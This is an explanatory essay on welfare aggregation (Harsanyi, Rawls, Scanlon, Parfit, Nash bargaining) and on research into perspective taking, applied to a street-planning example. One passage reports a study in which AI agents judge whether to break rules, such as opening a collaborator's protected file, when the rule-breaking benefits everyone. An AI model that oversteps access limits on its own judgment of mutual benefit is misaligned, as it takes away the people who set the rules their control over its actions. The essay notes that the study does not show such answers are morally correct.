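The city could not tell from any choice the shopkeepers make which set of numbers is right. On either scale they rank the options K, B, P and are indifferent between the bus lane and the same gamble, because ⅓ × 16 + ⅔ × 4 = 8. Their choices show how large the gap between K and B is compared with the gap between B and P, but not how large either gap is compared with a resident's. Multiplying the shopkeepers' original numbers by anything above about 1.7 makes K win. Multiplying only the commuters' numbers by five makes B win, with 13.85 to P's 13.8. Hammond points out that enough rescaling can make any one person a dictator over a finite set of options.

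An observer who imagines being each person still faces the problem of interpersonal comparison, because they have to decide how much better or worse it would be to be one person than another.

*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi, 1975) argues that such comparisons have a definite meaning. Harsanyi assumes that the same basic psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, so if I had your biological inheritance and life history, I would have your utility function. Comparing your utility with mine then amounts to comparing two possible states of myself. He concedes that we know too little about these laws, and about one another, to avoid errors. But we compare people's gains whenever we decide which friend needs our time more. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that the comparisons are meaningless, but it gives a city much less help in choosing between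 8 and 16.

We could set a common scale by giving each person's worst option a 0 and their best a 1. For the street, the averages would then be 0.45 for K, 0.48 for B and 0.55 for P, whether or not we had doubled the shopkeepers' scores. But someone who barely cares about the street would then count as much as someone whose livelihood depends on it. *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (Gandjour, 2024) raises a similar objection to Harsanyi's proposal to convert everyone's utility into a common unit.

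In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng uses an older idea, the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice, to defend comparing different people's welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that counting these increases assumes each one is worth the same to everyone. On that assumption, a more sensitive person would automatically gain more from the same rise in income.

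Hammond suggests asking the observer to choose between different chances of becoming each person, as well as between options with an equal chance of being anyone. The observer's willingness to accept a slightly lower chance of being a resident in return for a slightly higher chance of being a shopkeeper would show how that observer scales the two lives. This fixes the scales for one observer, but Hammond doesn't claim that another observer would make the same trades.

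### Do the numbers measure welfare?

The theorems add up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which may not measure how well people's lives go, even once the scales for comparing people are settled. Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark raised this objection.

Suppose that the doubled shopkeeper figures and the other groups' original figures are true amounts of well-being, and that everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. People with such utilities are cautious and would rather keep a moderate amount of well-being than bet it on double or nothing. Adding up well-being still favours K, but averaging the square roots gives 1.95 for K, 2.06 for B and 2.45 for P, which favours P. The second calculation is a form of *prioritarianism*, which gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. Harsanyi's theorems are compatible with prioritarianism, so they need a further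 premise to support utilitarianism.

Harsanyi thought that choices between gambles show how much things matter to people. If a man pays $5 for one chance in a thousand of winning $1,000, Harsanyi infers that the prize has at least a thousand times as much utility for him as the $5. But the man may badly need a large sum, or he may just enjoy lotteries, and we can't tell which from the purchase.

Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "well-being" had an exact quantitative meaning before decision theory. She compares it to the size of a box. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through a door, but "twice the size" could mean twice the side length or twice the volume. Harsanyi chose one way to measure well-being, and Greaves considers the dispute largely semantic. But a city would also have to choose a measure, and there are others. Health economists, for instance,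 ask how many years in one state of health are worth as much as one year in a better state. If two measures led to different plans for the street, calling the disagreement semantic wouldn't help the city choose between them.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that, whichever measure of well-being one picks, the aggregation theorem ties the right attitude to risk to the right attitude to inequality. If it is right to be cautious with one person's well-being, it is also right to give priority to the worse off. If a gamble with one person's well-being is as good as getting its expected value for certain, it is right to simply add up everyone's well-being.

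### Would every observer agree?

Mongin doubts that impartial observers would have the same extended preferences. He adapts a fable by La Fontaine in which a banker envies a cheerful shoemaker. In Mongin's version, each man understands the other's life perfectly and neither makes a mistake, yet the banker would rather be poor and cheerful and the shoemaker would rather be rich and worried.

Harsanyi believed that complete psychological knowledge would remove such disagreements. Mongin replies that this knowledge could make observers agree about amounts of utility, but that Harsanyi was wrong to infer that they would share the same extended preferences. Two observers who know all the causes of human desires might agree on how satisfied the banker and the shoemaker are but disagree about which of them they would rather be. If their extended preferences differ, each observer calculates their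 own average, and two impartial people may choose different plans for the street. Two models, or one model on two occasions, could disagree for the same reason without either being biased towards a group.

Mongin also questions the assumption of equal chances, because not knowing who I will be doesn't imply that I am equally likely to be anyone. If an observer assigns a 60% chance to being a shopkeeper, 25% to being a commuter and 15% to being a resident, then with the original utilities K has the highest expected utility at 5.1, followed by P at 4.2 and B at 4.15.

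One can instead defend equal chances as a moral requirement to give everyone the same weight, as Harsanyi also does. This requirement is plausible, but Mongin reasonably objects that it assumes equal weights from the start. On this reading, the lottery clarifies what equal weighting involves but gives no independent reason to weight people equally.

Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, object less to the concept of an extended preference than other critics do. They are more sceptical that it can rescue the view that well-being consists in getting what one prefers. Depending on its details, the theory will conflict with the ordinary version of that view, yield too few comparisons between people, or bring other odd commitments. For example, comparisons would be too few if one life counted as better than another only when all observers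 preferred it. Neither the banker nor the shoemaker would then be better off than the other, because observers don't all prefer the same life.

### Caring about people without becoming them

The legal scholar Matthew Adler raises the problem that some features may be essential to who a person is, and an observer can't take on someone else's essential features without ceasing to be the same person. More knowledge wouldn't solve this problem. Gandjour reports Adler's example of an observer, born in 1980, who has to compare a life in the first century BC with one in the 16th century AD. If being born in 1980 is essential to who she is, she can't coherently ask how it would be for her to live either life.

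Mongin thinks Harsanyi can avoid the problem, because the observer only has to work out what she would prefer under the influences that shaped the other person's desires, without becoming that person. But she may be unable to share some of those influences, such as growing up in ancient Rome.

Adler proposes replacing empathy with sympathy. The observer cares about the person without reservation and asks which life she would want for them, rather than imagining being them. She can then take all the person's features into account, including their date of birth, without having to share any. Sympathy also solves another problem that Adler found. An impartial observer might not mind whether she is the richest or the poorest member of a society, since the society is the same either way. Her indifference doesn't mean the two lives are equally good, and someone who cared about the poorest person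 would see the difference.

Depending on the approach, a model would be instructed either to imagine being a resident or to imagine wanting the best for one. It can do the latter without pretending to have the resident's life, but sympathy risks becoming paternalistic. Adler allows the observer to consider a person's preferences without treating them as decisive, so the observer could resemble a parent who insists on spinach because it is good for the child. Gandjour adds that sympathy still doesn't let us determine how much more one person gains than another, so the scaling problem remains.

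### Many people or one?

John Rawls would object to adding up people's welfare even if the observer had imagined and measured everything correctly. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) argues that utilitarianism treats many persons as if they were one. I can sensibly accept a miserable week for a better summer, because I experience both. An observer who takes on everyone's desires and then maximises the total makes the same kind of trade between different people's lives.

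To the observer, pedestrianising the street looks like a good bet. Compared with keeping the cars, it brings a 40% chance of losing 6 points, a 35% chance of gaining 6 and a 25% chance of gaining 8. But nobody on the street faces this bet, because the shopkeepers are certain to lose 6 points, and the residents' gains don't make up for that loss. Rawls, who was concerned with rights and the basic institutions of a society rather than with traffic plans, held that justice does not let a larger sum of advantages for many outweigh the sacrifices of a few.

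Rawls also asks people to choose without knowing their social position or talents, behind what he calls a *veil of ignorance*. They pursue their own interests, but unlike Harsanyi's observer, they don't assign probabilities to being any particular person, because Rawls sees no objective grounds for assuming equal chances. Instead, they follow the *maximin* rule, judging each arrangement by its worst possible result. This rule leads to Rawls's *difference principle*, that institutions should serve the interests of the worst-off.

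With the street's original numbers, P is the best option under both maximin and average utility. After the shopkeepers' numbers are doubled, K has the highest average utility, but P is still best under maximin because the worst-off get 4 points under P and 0 under K or B. Maximin is less sensitive to this change of scale, though applying it still requires comparing people to identify the worst-off.

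Harsanyi replied that maximin is an irrational way to choose under uncertainty. Suppose you live in New York and can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, which has a tiny chance of killing you. If you followed maximin, you would have to stay in New York, however small that chance and however much you wanted the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, you could never cross a street. Harsanyi also argued that people who follow maximin still use probabilities implicitly, because they act as if the worst outcome were almost certain.

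Harsanyi also attacked Rawls's difference principle. In his example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. Harsanyi argued that the difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, while common sense gives it to the patient it would restore to health. Rawls appealed to Kant's principle that we should never treat people merely as means. Harsanyi answered that denying someone a drug to which they had no prior claim doesn't use them as a means to anything.

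These examples are strong evidence against giving the worst-off absolute priority. Harsanyi allowed that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only where maximising expected utility would do about as well. However, Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the disagreement was never mainly about decision theory. In his reading, Rawls designed his veil of ignorance to express autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality, while Harsanyi's assumption of an equal chance of being anyone expresses an ideal of impersonality.

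Rejecting maximin therefore doesn't answer the complaint about treating many people as one. A shopkeeper who loses her business can accept that the plan was a good bet for someone with an equal chance of being anyone. She can still ask why that should matter to her, since she was never going to be a resident. T. M. Scanlon addresses her question without a veil of ignorance or a lottery. In his contractualism, the test is whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind the decision.

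## Can a decision be justified to each person without adding anything up?

The city could answer the shopkeeper by comparing her loss with a single resident's, without averaging or adding anything up. Pedestrianising the street (P) would leave her 6 points worse off than keeping the cars (K), but keeping the cars would leave each resident 8 points worse off than pedestrianising. Her objection to pedestrianising is serious, but each resident has a stronger objection to keeping the cars.

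### Comparing objections one at a time

Scanlon developed this kind of answer in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his account, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, the people who accept or reject the principles know their own circumstances, unlike the people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. They take account of others because they want to be able to justify themselves to those people, rather than because they might turn out to be one of them.

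A burden gives someone a reason to reject a principle, but rejecting it is unreasonable if every alternative would burden somebody else more. People may object only on their own behalf, so a hundred people with small complaints can't pool them into a large one.

To apply this to the street, we can take the options two at a time and ask who would lose most from each.

| Choice | Largest individual loss from the first | Largest individual loss from the second | Winner |
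|---|---|---|---|
| K or P | 8 (residents) | 6 (shopkeepers) | P |
| B or P | 10 (residents) | 2 (shopkeepers) | P |
| K or B | 7 (commuters) | 4 (shopkeepers) | B |

P beats both alternatives and also had the highest average utility. But pairwise comparison doesn't account for group size. If the street had 64 shopkeepers, 35 commuters and one resident, K would have the highest average utility (5.14, against 5.01 for B and 3.48 for P), but P would still win the pairwise comparison because of the one resident. Pairwise comparison also requires everyone's utilities to be on a common scale. Doubling the shopkeepers' scores, for example, raises their loss under P to 12 points, and K wins.

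Points are only a stand-in for the reasons Scanlon has in mind. Someone can object that a rule assigning a burden by race fails to respect them as a person, even if a lottery would put the same burden on somebody.

Scanlon's test also applies to general principles rather than single decisions. In an example from Derek Parfit, Grey could donate an organ, losing a few years of life, to give White many more years. If we compare only those losses, Grey must donate. Scanlon (2025) replies in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* that everyone has reason to want secure possession of their own organs. Under a principle that gives organs to whoever would benefit most, White couldn't count on keeping Grey's organ either. The shopkeepers could similarly argue that nobody can plan a business in a city that rearranges its streets whenever someone else stands to gain more.

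### One large loss against many small ones

Suppose a city must choose between a plan in which one person loses 50 points and a plan in which a hundred people lose 1 point each. If the city adds up the losses, it should choose the first plan, because 50 is less than 100. If it compares losses person by person, it should choose the second, because no one would lose more than 1 point, and this would be true even if a million people each lost 1 point.

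In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room during the live broadcast of a World Cup match. In the website Politika's version, he is receiving very painful electric shocks, and the only way to spare him is to interrupt the broadcast for about fifteen minutes. Millions of people are watching. If there are enough of them, their lost enjoyment adds up to more than Jones's pain, and a utilitarian should leave him there until the match ends. On Scanlon's account, the station should stop the broadcast because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's.

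Pairwise comparison is risky for a model that has to imagine people's objections, because the result depends on the single largest objection on each side. If the model overlooks Jones, or invents a viewer with a desperate need to see the match, it can get the wrong answer even if it has imagined everyone else accurately. In a sum, small errors about a hundred people tend to cancel out if they run in both directions.

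### Do numbers ever count?

Ignoring numbers is harder to defend when everyone has the same amount to lose, but *Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek, 1977) defends it even then. Taurek imagines having a drug that six people need to survive. One of them, David, needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Taurek rejects the view, which many people find obvious, that we should save the five because five deaths are worse than one. He thinks David could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?", since David's own death is worse for David and nobody suffers the other five deaths combined. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance.

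He also argues that David would do nothing wrong by keeping the drug if it belonged to him, and that a friend of David's could rightly give it to him. Taurek thinks that if there were a real duty to save the five, merely liking David couldn't cancel it. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, answers that people may give priority to themselves and to those they love. David's permission is only to save himself, so a stranger with no ties to any of the six doesn't share it.

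Taurek finds the idea of a sum of different people's pain confused. Parfit replies that the idea makes sense within one life, where fifty headaches could be worse than one migraine. The person never feels all fifty at once, yet together they involve more suffering. "More suffering" means the same thing when fifty people have one headache each. Taurek also claimed that saving the larger group fails to show equal concern for each person, to which Parfit replied, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

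Parfit's reply is convincing where the harms are equal. It doesn't imply that we should always prevent the larger total harm, and Parfit leaves room for the view that we should prevent one great harm rather than many much smaller ones, even if the small ones add up to a worse outcome.

### Breaking ties, and what ties leave out

Scanlon agreed that a rescuer should save the larger group, and he tried to explain why without adding up claims. Suppose the tide is rising around two rocks, with one swimmer on each. Their claims balance, so the rescuer may toss a coin. If a second swimmer joins the first rock and the rescuer still tosses a coin, the new swimmer can complain that the rescuer is acting as if they weren't there. Scanlon concluded that the extra claim should break the tie.

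The philosopher Michael Otsuka objected that neither of the two swimmers, taken alone, has a stronger claim than the swimmer on the other rock. Scanlon's argument works only if we consider the two together, which he had ruled out. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, also finds that Scanlon's solution fails, but thinks a moral theory centred on individuals can justify aggregation in another way.

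Tie-breaking can't help when the harms are unequal, as they are in several of Parfit's cases. In one, either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people each suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. The one person has the strongest individual complaint, by a single day. In another, Blue and a million other people will die at 30 unless we help. We can let Blue live to 70, or let everyone, including Blue, live to 35. By pairwise comparison, we should give Blue her 40 extra years and the others nothing, a conclusion Parfit calls clearly false.

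Parfit also explained our sympathy with people like Jones differently. Suppose Blue faces 100 days of pain, many others face 10 days each, and we can spare either Blue or the others. Most of us would spare Blue. Now suppose everyone faces 100 days, and we can either spare Blue all of hers or spare everyone, including Blue, 10 days. Blue would still gain far more from the first option than anyone would from the second, but now it seems better to help everyone. Parfit inferred that we side with Blue in the first case because she would otherwise be so much worse off than the others, not because she has the most to gain.

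If Parfit is right, the choice between one person losing 50 and a hundred people each losing 1 depends on how well off they are to begin with. If everyone starts at 60, the one person would fall to 10, far below the rest. If that person starts at 110 and the others at 10, the one person would still have 60 after the loss, and the hundred have a stronger claim to protection than pairwise comparison gives them.

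Scanlon now thinks it was a mistake to compare each objection only with the strongest opposing one. Contractualism requires taking everyone's reasons into account, he writes, and a principle that lets a rescuer save the smaller group doesn't do that. On his revised view, only an individual can reject a principle, but that person must consider everyone else's reasons. If five swimmers are on one rock and one is on another, the lone swimmer's reason and that of one of the five counterbalance each other, leaving four reasons for saving the five. The lone swimmer therefore can't reasonably reject a principle of saving them. This view lets many small reasons together defeat someone's objection, but it still doesn't let them combine to form an objection.

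For unequal harms, the revised view needs an exchange rate, such as how many cases of paraplegia would counterbalance a death. Scanlon knows of no satisfactory general account of such rates. Instead, he protects Jones by holding that reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision. A stranger's brief enjoyment isn't relevant when deciding whether to relieve someone's great pain, but it is relevant when the station schedules routine maintenance, and then the number of viewers matters too. Scanlon accepts that relevance is broadly a moral question. His view is more plausible than ignoring numbers altogether, but someone has to judge which interests count before adding them up.

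### Multiplying instead of adding

The *Nash product*, from the mathematician John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining, is a rule that takes into account both the total gain and how evenly people share it. For each option, we multiply together everyone's gains compared with having no agreement, then choose the option with the largest product.

| | First person | Second person | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
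| Outcome X | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Outcome Y | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |

Maximising the sum selects X, while maximising the product selects Y. But the product doesn't always favour the more equal outcome. An outcome that gave the two people 20 and 4 would have a product of 80, which is higher than Y's, while maximin would still select Y because nobody gets less than 5 there.

Maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms, so raising one person from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising another from 10 to 20. Suppose everyone starts with a gain of 60, and the choice is between one person losing 50 and many people losing 1 each. Maximising the sum favours sparing the many once there are more than 50 of them, maximising the product does so once there are 107, and pairwise comparison never does, however many there are.

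The product also avoids part of the problem of interpersonal comparison. Doubling one person's gains doubles the product for every option, so the ranking stays the same. The city therefore wouldn't have to decide whether keeping the cars is worth 8 or 16 to a shopkeeper, but it would have to decide what happens without an agreement. Suppose the second person in the table would be 10 points worse off without a deal than we had assumed. Their gain rises to 11 under X and 15 under Y, and the products become 110 and 75, so X wins.

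On the street, the cars presumably stay if there is no agreement. The shopkeepers lose from both alternatives, so they could veto any change unless the others compensated them. Scanlon's test gives them no such veto. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes his view from the tradition of Thomas Hobbes, in which self-interested people bargain for mutual advantage. The Nash product is closer to Hobbes. Someone who can comfortably walk away from a deal is in a strong bargaining position, but that doesn't give them a stronger moral claim.

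### Which rule do people find fair?

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested the sum of people's benefits against the product. They asked adults in the United States to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size, and to choose the "best compromise". The proposals shortened waiting times, cut travel times, lowered the cost of a medical visit or lengthened lives. In one scenario, a proposal saves the first group $1 a visit and the other two groups $101 each, while another saves every group $51. The unequal proposal has the larger sum (203 against 153), and the equal one has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

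The survey had four versions, with 102 people in each. One version used only text. The others added a bar chart whose areas matched the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volumes matched the product, or both charts. Each version produced 216 answers to scenarios in which the two rules disagreed. With text alone, people chose the product's option 116 times and the sum's option 37 times. In each version with charts, they chose the product's option between 145 and 165 times and the sum's between 24 and 38 times. Random guessing would have selected each option about 72 times. Even people who saw only the bar chart preferred the product's option.

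The text-only answers are weaker evidence than the others. When both rules selected the same proposal, people without a chart picked it only 56 times out of 132, and guessing would have produced 44. The experiment also doesn't distinguish the product from every other rule that gives weight to equality. Moore and colleagues compared it with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality. People preferred the product wherever the two rules gave different answers, but at some penalty sizes the answers were always the same. The word "compromise" may also have drawn people towards proposals that gave every group something.

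The team gave language models the same scenarios, with written descriptions of the calculations instead of the charts. GPT-4 also preferred the option favoured by the product when the rules disagreed. But in the simpler set of scenarios, when both rules favoured the same proposal, it chose that proposal more often than chance only if the prompt described the product. Something other than these two rules probably drove its choices. Smaller models made choices closer to random. GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models may choose differently.

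The choice of rule matters more in some cases than in others. When Moore and colleagues applied both rules to three existing datasets of moral and social judgments, the rules disagreed in about 0.7% to 1.5% of cases. In scenarios with random outcomes between 1 and 101, they disagreed 17% of the time.

### Approximating an agreement

Virtual bargaining is one method in a wider proposal that Levine and colleagues call *resource-rational contractualism*. They use the Nash product to define the ideal agreement, and argue that an AI system should put only as much effort into approximating it as the case deserves. Real negotiations take the most effort, and virtual bargaining takes less. The system could also imagine what would happen if everyone felt free to act in the same way. With even less effort, it could apply weights for people's welfare it had settled on earlier, or follow an existing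 rule, such as not interfering with other people's property.

Formally, the system picks the method *m* with the highest expected value of

Δ*u*₁(*x*ₘ) × … × Δ*u*ₙ(*x*ₘ) − *C*(*m*, *x*ₘ)

Here *x*ₘ is the arrangement the method leads to, Δ*u*ᵢ is person *i*'s gain over not cooperating, and *C* is the cost of the method, including computing and asking people for information. Simulating a negotiation is worthwhile if the information it provides is expected to improve the result by more than the simulation costs. But subtracting a cost brings back the problem of scale. Doubling one person's scores doubles the product but doesn't change the cost, so an arbitrary choice of scale can change how much effort the system should make.

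The rules that take little effort to apply are meant to stand in for agreements. Levine and colleagues imagine a town that bans noise after 10 p.m., where all the neighbours have agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve. Police who don't know about the agreement would reasonably enforce the ban. A system that knew about it, and understood the ban as a rough guide to what neighbours usually want, could justify an exception.

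To test the idea, the team wrote 240 cases in which an AI agent might break a rule, for instance by opening a protected file belonging to a research collaborator it can't reach. In the 120 easy cases, following the rule and simulating a bargain give the same answer. In the 120 hard cases, breaking the rule does a little harm and benefits everyone, including the person the rule protects. Four models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini) answered under four sets of instructions.

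The models wrote little but did badly on the hard cases when they were instructed to follow rules. With instructions to simulate a bargain, they were almost always right but wrote the most. In a third prompt, they were instructed to apply a rule if the case was ordinary or the stakes were low, and to simulate a bargain if it was unusual and more was at stake. This gave results in between and seemed to help o4-mini, the smallest model, the most. With a minimal prompt for just a yes or no, the models were cheap to run and reasonably accurate, though less so on the hard cases.

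An answer was counted as "right" if it matched the team's own labels, which mark the mutually beneficial action as correct. The bargaining prompt instructed the models to maximise mutual benefit and ignore prior assumptions about rights. The high scores are therefore good evidence that models can carry out the method, but not that the method gives morally correct answers.

A system that works this way needs simulation to estimate what each person would gain, what would happen without an agreement, and which other options people might propose. It also needs one rule for turning those estimates into a decision, such as the largest product, and another for when to simulate at all. The second rule is hard to get right because a case may look ordinary until one imagines how it affects the people involved. A model that classed the shopping street as a routine traffic scheme would apply the usual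 rule and never simulate the resident with the strongest objection.

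## When people imagine another person's view, do they get it right?

Simulating the resident with the strongest objection helps only if the simulation resembles a real resident. Psychologists have long studied this problem in people. They call imagining what another person thinks or feels *perspective taking*. In a typical experiment, they tell some participants to imagine being in another person's position and compare them with participants who get no such instruction.

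Perspective taking could make people less self-centred in their judgments, more caring towards the other person, or more accurate about what that person thinks. Either of the first two effects is easy to mistake for the third, because someone who has worked hard to imagine a neighbour's life may well feel that they understand the neighbour better.

### Less self-centred judgments

People often assume that others know what they know. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) measured this with a story about a girl, Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. Her sister then moves it to a red one. Vicki can't know about the move, so participants who expect her to look in the red container are relying on their own knowledge instead of hers. Participants estimated the chance that she would look there first. Across four experiments, the average estimates ranged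 from 21% to 39% among participants given no special instructions, and from 17% to 30% among those who had tried to imagine Vicki's perspective.

People also tend to overestimate their share of joint work. In a classic study, husbands and wives each estimated their own share of household jobs such as shopping and making breakfast, and the two shares added up to more than 100%. One reason is that people are always present for their own work but miss much of everyone else's. In later experiments, people claimed less credit after thinking about each of their collaborators individually.

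That correction can have a drawback. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006), in *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups*, surveyed people who had co-written academic articles. They asked some only about their own share of the work, and told others to consider each co-author's contribution first. Across four experiments, including this one, when people considered others' contributions, those who had done much of the work were less satisfied than those who had done little, and less keen to work with the group again. They had noticed how little some of the others had done.

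Galinsky and Moskowitz (2000), in *Perspective-taking*, found that perspective taking also made people rely less on stereotypes, including stereotypes of the elderly, and reduced favouritism between groups that had no meaning outside the experiment. They suggest that perspective takers apply their self-image to the other person, so their ideas of themselves and of that person overlap more.

If this explanation is right, a young person who sees an old man as more like herself may treat him more fairly without understanding him any better. Eyal and colleagues add that common beliefs about age groups are fairly accurate, so setting them aside could make her judgments of him less accurate.

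### More concern for the other person

Earlier research found that imagining how someone in need is affected by their situation led people to offer more help. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter, Berhane et al., 2020) collected 177 comparisons from 85 papers to measure how much imagining adds to people's concern. Participants learned about a person in distress, then rated how compassionate or sympathetic they felt.

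Most of the comparisons were between people told to imagine the person's feelings and people told to stay objective and detached. The imagining group reported 0.68 standard deviations more concern. But in studies that also had a group with no instructions, most of the gap came from the detached group. Compared with no instructions, staying detached lowered concern by 0.45 standard deviations, while imagining raised it by only 0.08, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

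People therefore seem to sympathise by default when they hear about somebody in trouble. If an experiment on helping compares imagining only with detachment, any difference may arise because detachment makes people less helpful, rather than because imagining makes them more helpful. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because journals may have favoured positive results. One method of correcting for this cuts the estimate from 0.68 to 0.05, although McAuliffe and colleagues think the true effect is moderate.

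### Twenty-five experiments on accuracy

Most people expect perspective taking to improve accuracy. When Eyal and colleagues described eight of their tests to 336 people online, about 68% predicted that participants who took the other person's perspective would do better, and 16% predicted that they would do worse.

Many earlier experiments could not settle the question because researchers had chosen situations in which people were known to disagree. If Democrats have to guess Republicans' views only on issues where the parties are opposed, those who stop projecting their own opinions will score better, even if they have learned nothing about Republicans. On other issues, the same change could make them less accurate. In one study of married couples, people would have predicted their spouses' preferences more accurately by assuming they were the same as their own.

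Eyal and colleagues began with 15 experiments, most of them using standard tests of how well people read strangers:

- naming the emotion in 24 photographs of faces or body postures
- choosing which of four words best describes a person's thoughts or feelings from each of 36 photographs of the area around the eyes
- telling genuine smiles from fake ones in 20 short videos
- telling true answers from false ones in 10 videos

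Participants told to take another person's perspective reported trying harder to do so and took longer to answer, but they scored 0.26 standard deviations lower than participants without special instructions. The results varied between experiments. In one test, perspective takers judged an average of 12.2 of 20 smiles correctly, compared with 13.7 for the control group. In a repeat of that test, perspective takers did better, averaging 14.1 against 12.4.

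A photograph of a stranger gives people little information, so the next nine experiments used pairs who knew each other or had at least talked. Some participants predicted how much their romantic partner would like activities such as bowling and doing the dishes. Others predicted a new acquaintance's taste in films, jokes or art, or what the other person in a mock performance review thought about a promotion. Perspective takers' predictions were slightly further from the real answers than the control group's, by 0.16 standard deviations. The two groups did about equally well on the number of answers they got exactly right and on the correlation between predicted and real answers.

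Pooling all 25 experiments gave an effect of *d* = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.32 to −0.13, where *d* is the difference between the two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average perspective taker did about as well as someone at the 41st percentile of the control group. This is a small loss, and Eyal and colleagues don't claim that perspective taking reliably makes people less accurate. The stronger result is that they found no improvement across so many experiments.

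### Asking instead of imagining

The last of the 25 experiments added *perspective getting*, which means asking another person what they think. The 104 couples who took part had been together for 10 years on average, and one partner in each couple predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale.

The control group could use any strategy they liked. The perspective takers spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, as if they were their partner, before predicting. Three other groups had five minutes to question their partners, one group about all the statements, one about only the even-numbered ones and one about only the odd-numbered ones. These couples discussed the statements aloud, so the predictors still had to turn what they heard into numbers.

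| | Exactly right, out of 20 | Average error in points | How many they thought they got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.90 | 1.46 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's perspective | 3.95 | 1.71 | 13.48 |
| Asked about even-numbered statements | 7.43 | 1.15 | 14.45 |
| Asked about odd-numbered statements | 6.35 | 1.21 | 13.53 |
| Asked about every statement | 8.60 | 0.88 | 14.80 |

Someone choosing numbers at random would get about 2.9 exactly right. The drop from 4.90 to 3.95 may be due to chance, but the perspective takers' larger average error was statistically significant. Asking about every statement cut the control group's average error by about 40%.

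People who had asked questions were more accurate than the control group only on the half of the statements that the couples discussed. The survey was designed so that an answer to one statement gave little clue to the others. Opinions in ordinary life are often connected, so a short conversation may reveal more there than it did in this study.

Participants had little idea how well they had done. Every group thought it had got more than 12 answers right, and people's estimates were only weakly related to their actual scores (correlation 0.15, not statistically significant). Confident participants were therefore not much more likely to be right than doubtful ones.

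Eyal and colleagues conclude that understanding someone better requires new information. Imagining another person's view leads people to use their existing beliefs differently, but those beliefs may be no more accurate than the ones they would have used otherwise. This explains well why accuracy didn't improve, but not why it fell slightly. The team tested whether perspective takers were thinking too hard or ignoring good intuitions, and neither explained the decline.

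They also concede that no number of experiments can prove that perspective taking never helps, and that asking can fail too, because people may lie or not know their own minds. They note that the control group was also trying to predict what someone thought, so the experiments tested the effect of extra imagining on people who were already thinking about the other person. Perspective taking might be more useful to someone who would otherwise forget that other people were involved.

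*Be Mindwise*, an excerpt from Epley's 2014 book, gives the example of Tony Hayward, the chief executive of BP during its oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Hayward told the public, "I would like my life back." He surely knew that local people had lost their livelihoods because of the spill, and he might not have said this if he had taken a moment to imagine how they would hear it.

Epley also describes how the American government could compare imagined views with real ones in 2010, when it was considering whether to let gay and lesbian soldiers serve openly. A group of 1,167 retired officers warned that this would damage morale and eventually break the all-volunteer force. The Pentagon instead surveyed 115,052 soldiers, of whom 70% expected no effect or a positive one. A study one year after the change called it a "non-event". The survey was the better guide, though the officers may have been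 expressing their own opposition as well as imagining how soldiers would react.

### How often people ask

Although asking works well, people don't always ask when they can. *The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* (2021) examined this in three studies. In the first, participants predicted how happy a partner would be with different ways of dividing money, and could message the partner at any time. Only 12 of the 46 asked anything relevant, and they predicted no better than the others. It was an easy case for projecting one's own feelings onto the partner, since most people feel much the same about getting the smaller share.

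In the second study, participants guessed what someone else thought ten products cost. Sixty-six of them could ask for that person's opinion of the products, but not directly for the price. Of these, 15 asked about all ten products and 25 asked about one or none. Having the option still made guesses more accurate, with an average error of 29 euros, compared with 37 euros for people who couldn't ask.

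The third study used pairs of friends on a video call. One friend had to predict the other's views on 21 statements, and some pairs had five minutes alone when they could discuss them. Of the 80 predictors with this option, 56 asked about at least one statement, but only 10 asked about all of them. Those who asked about more statements predicted more accurately. Half of the 80 had heard beforehand that asking is the most effective strategy. This half asked about an average of 10.3 statements, compared with 7.2 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

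Predictors who expected to do well asked fewer questions, but their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Some thought asking was too easy, or wanted to work out the answers themselves. Asking probably felt like cheating at a game, so people may ask more when a mistake would matter. Still, the predictors were alone with the friend who knew all the answers, and on average they discussed fewer than half the statements.

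### Imagining a rival

Imagining other people's views can make someone's idea of fairness less self-centred without making their behaviour less selfish. Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006), in *When perspective taking increases taking*, found that people who considered the views of others in their group said it would be fair to take less of a shared resource, but then took more of it. They call this *reactive egoism*. When people are competing, thinking about their rivals leads them to expect selfishness, and they respond by being more selfish. The effect was weaker when people were cooperating.

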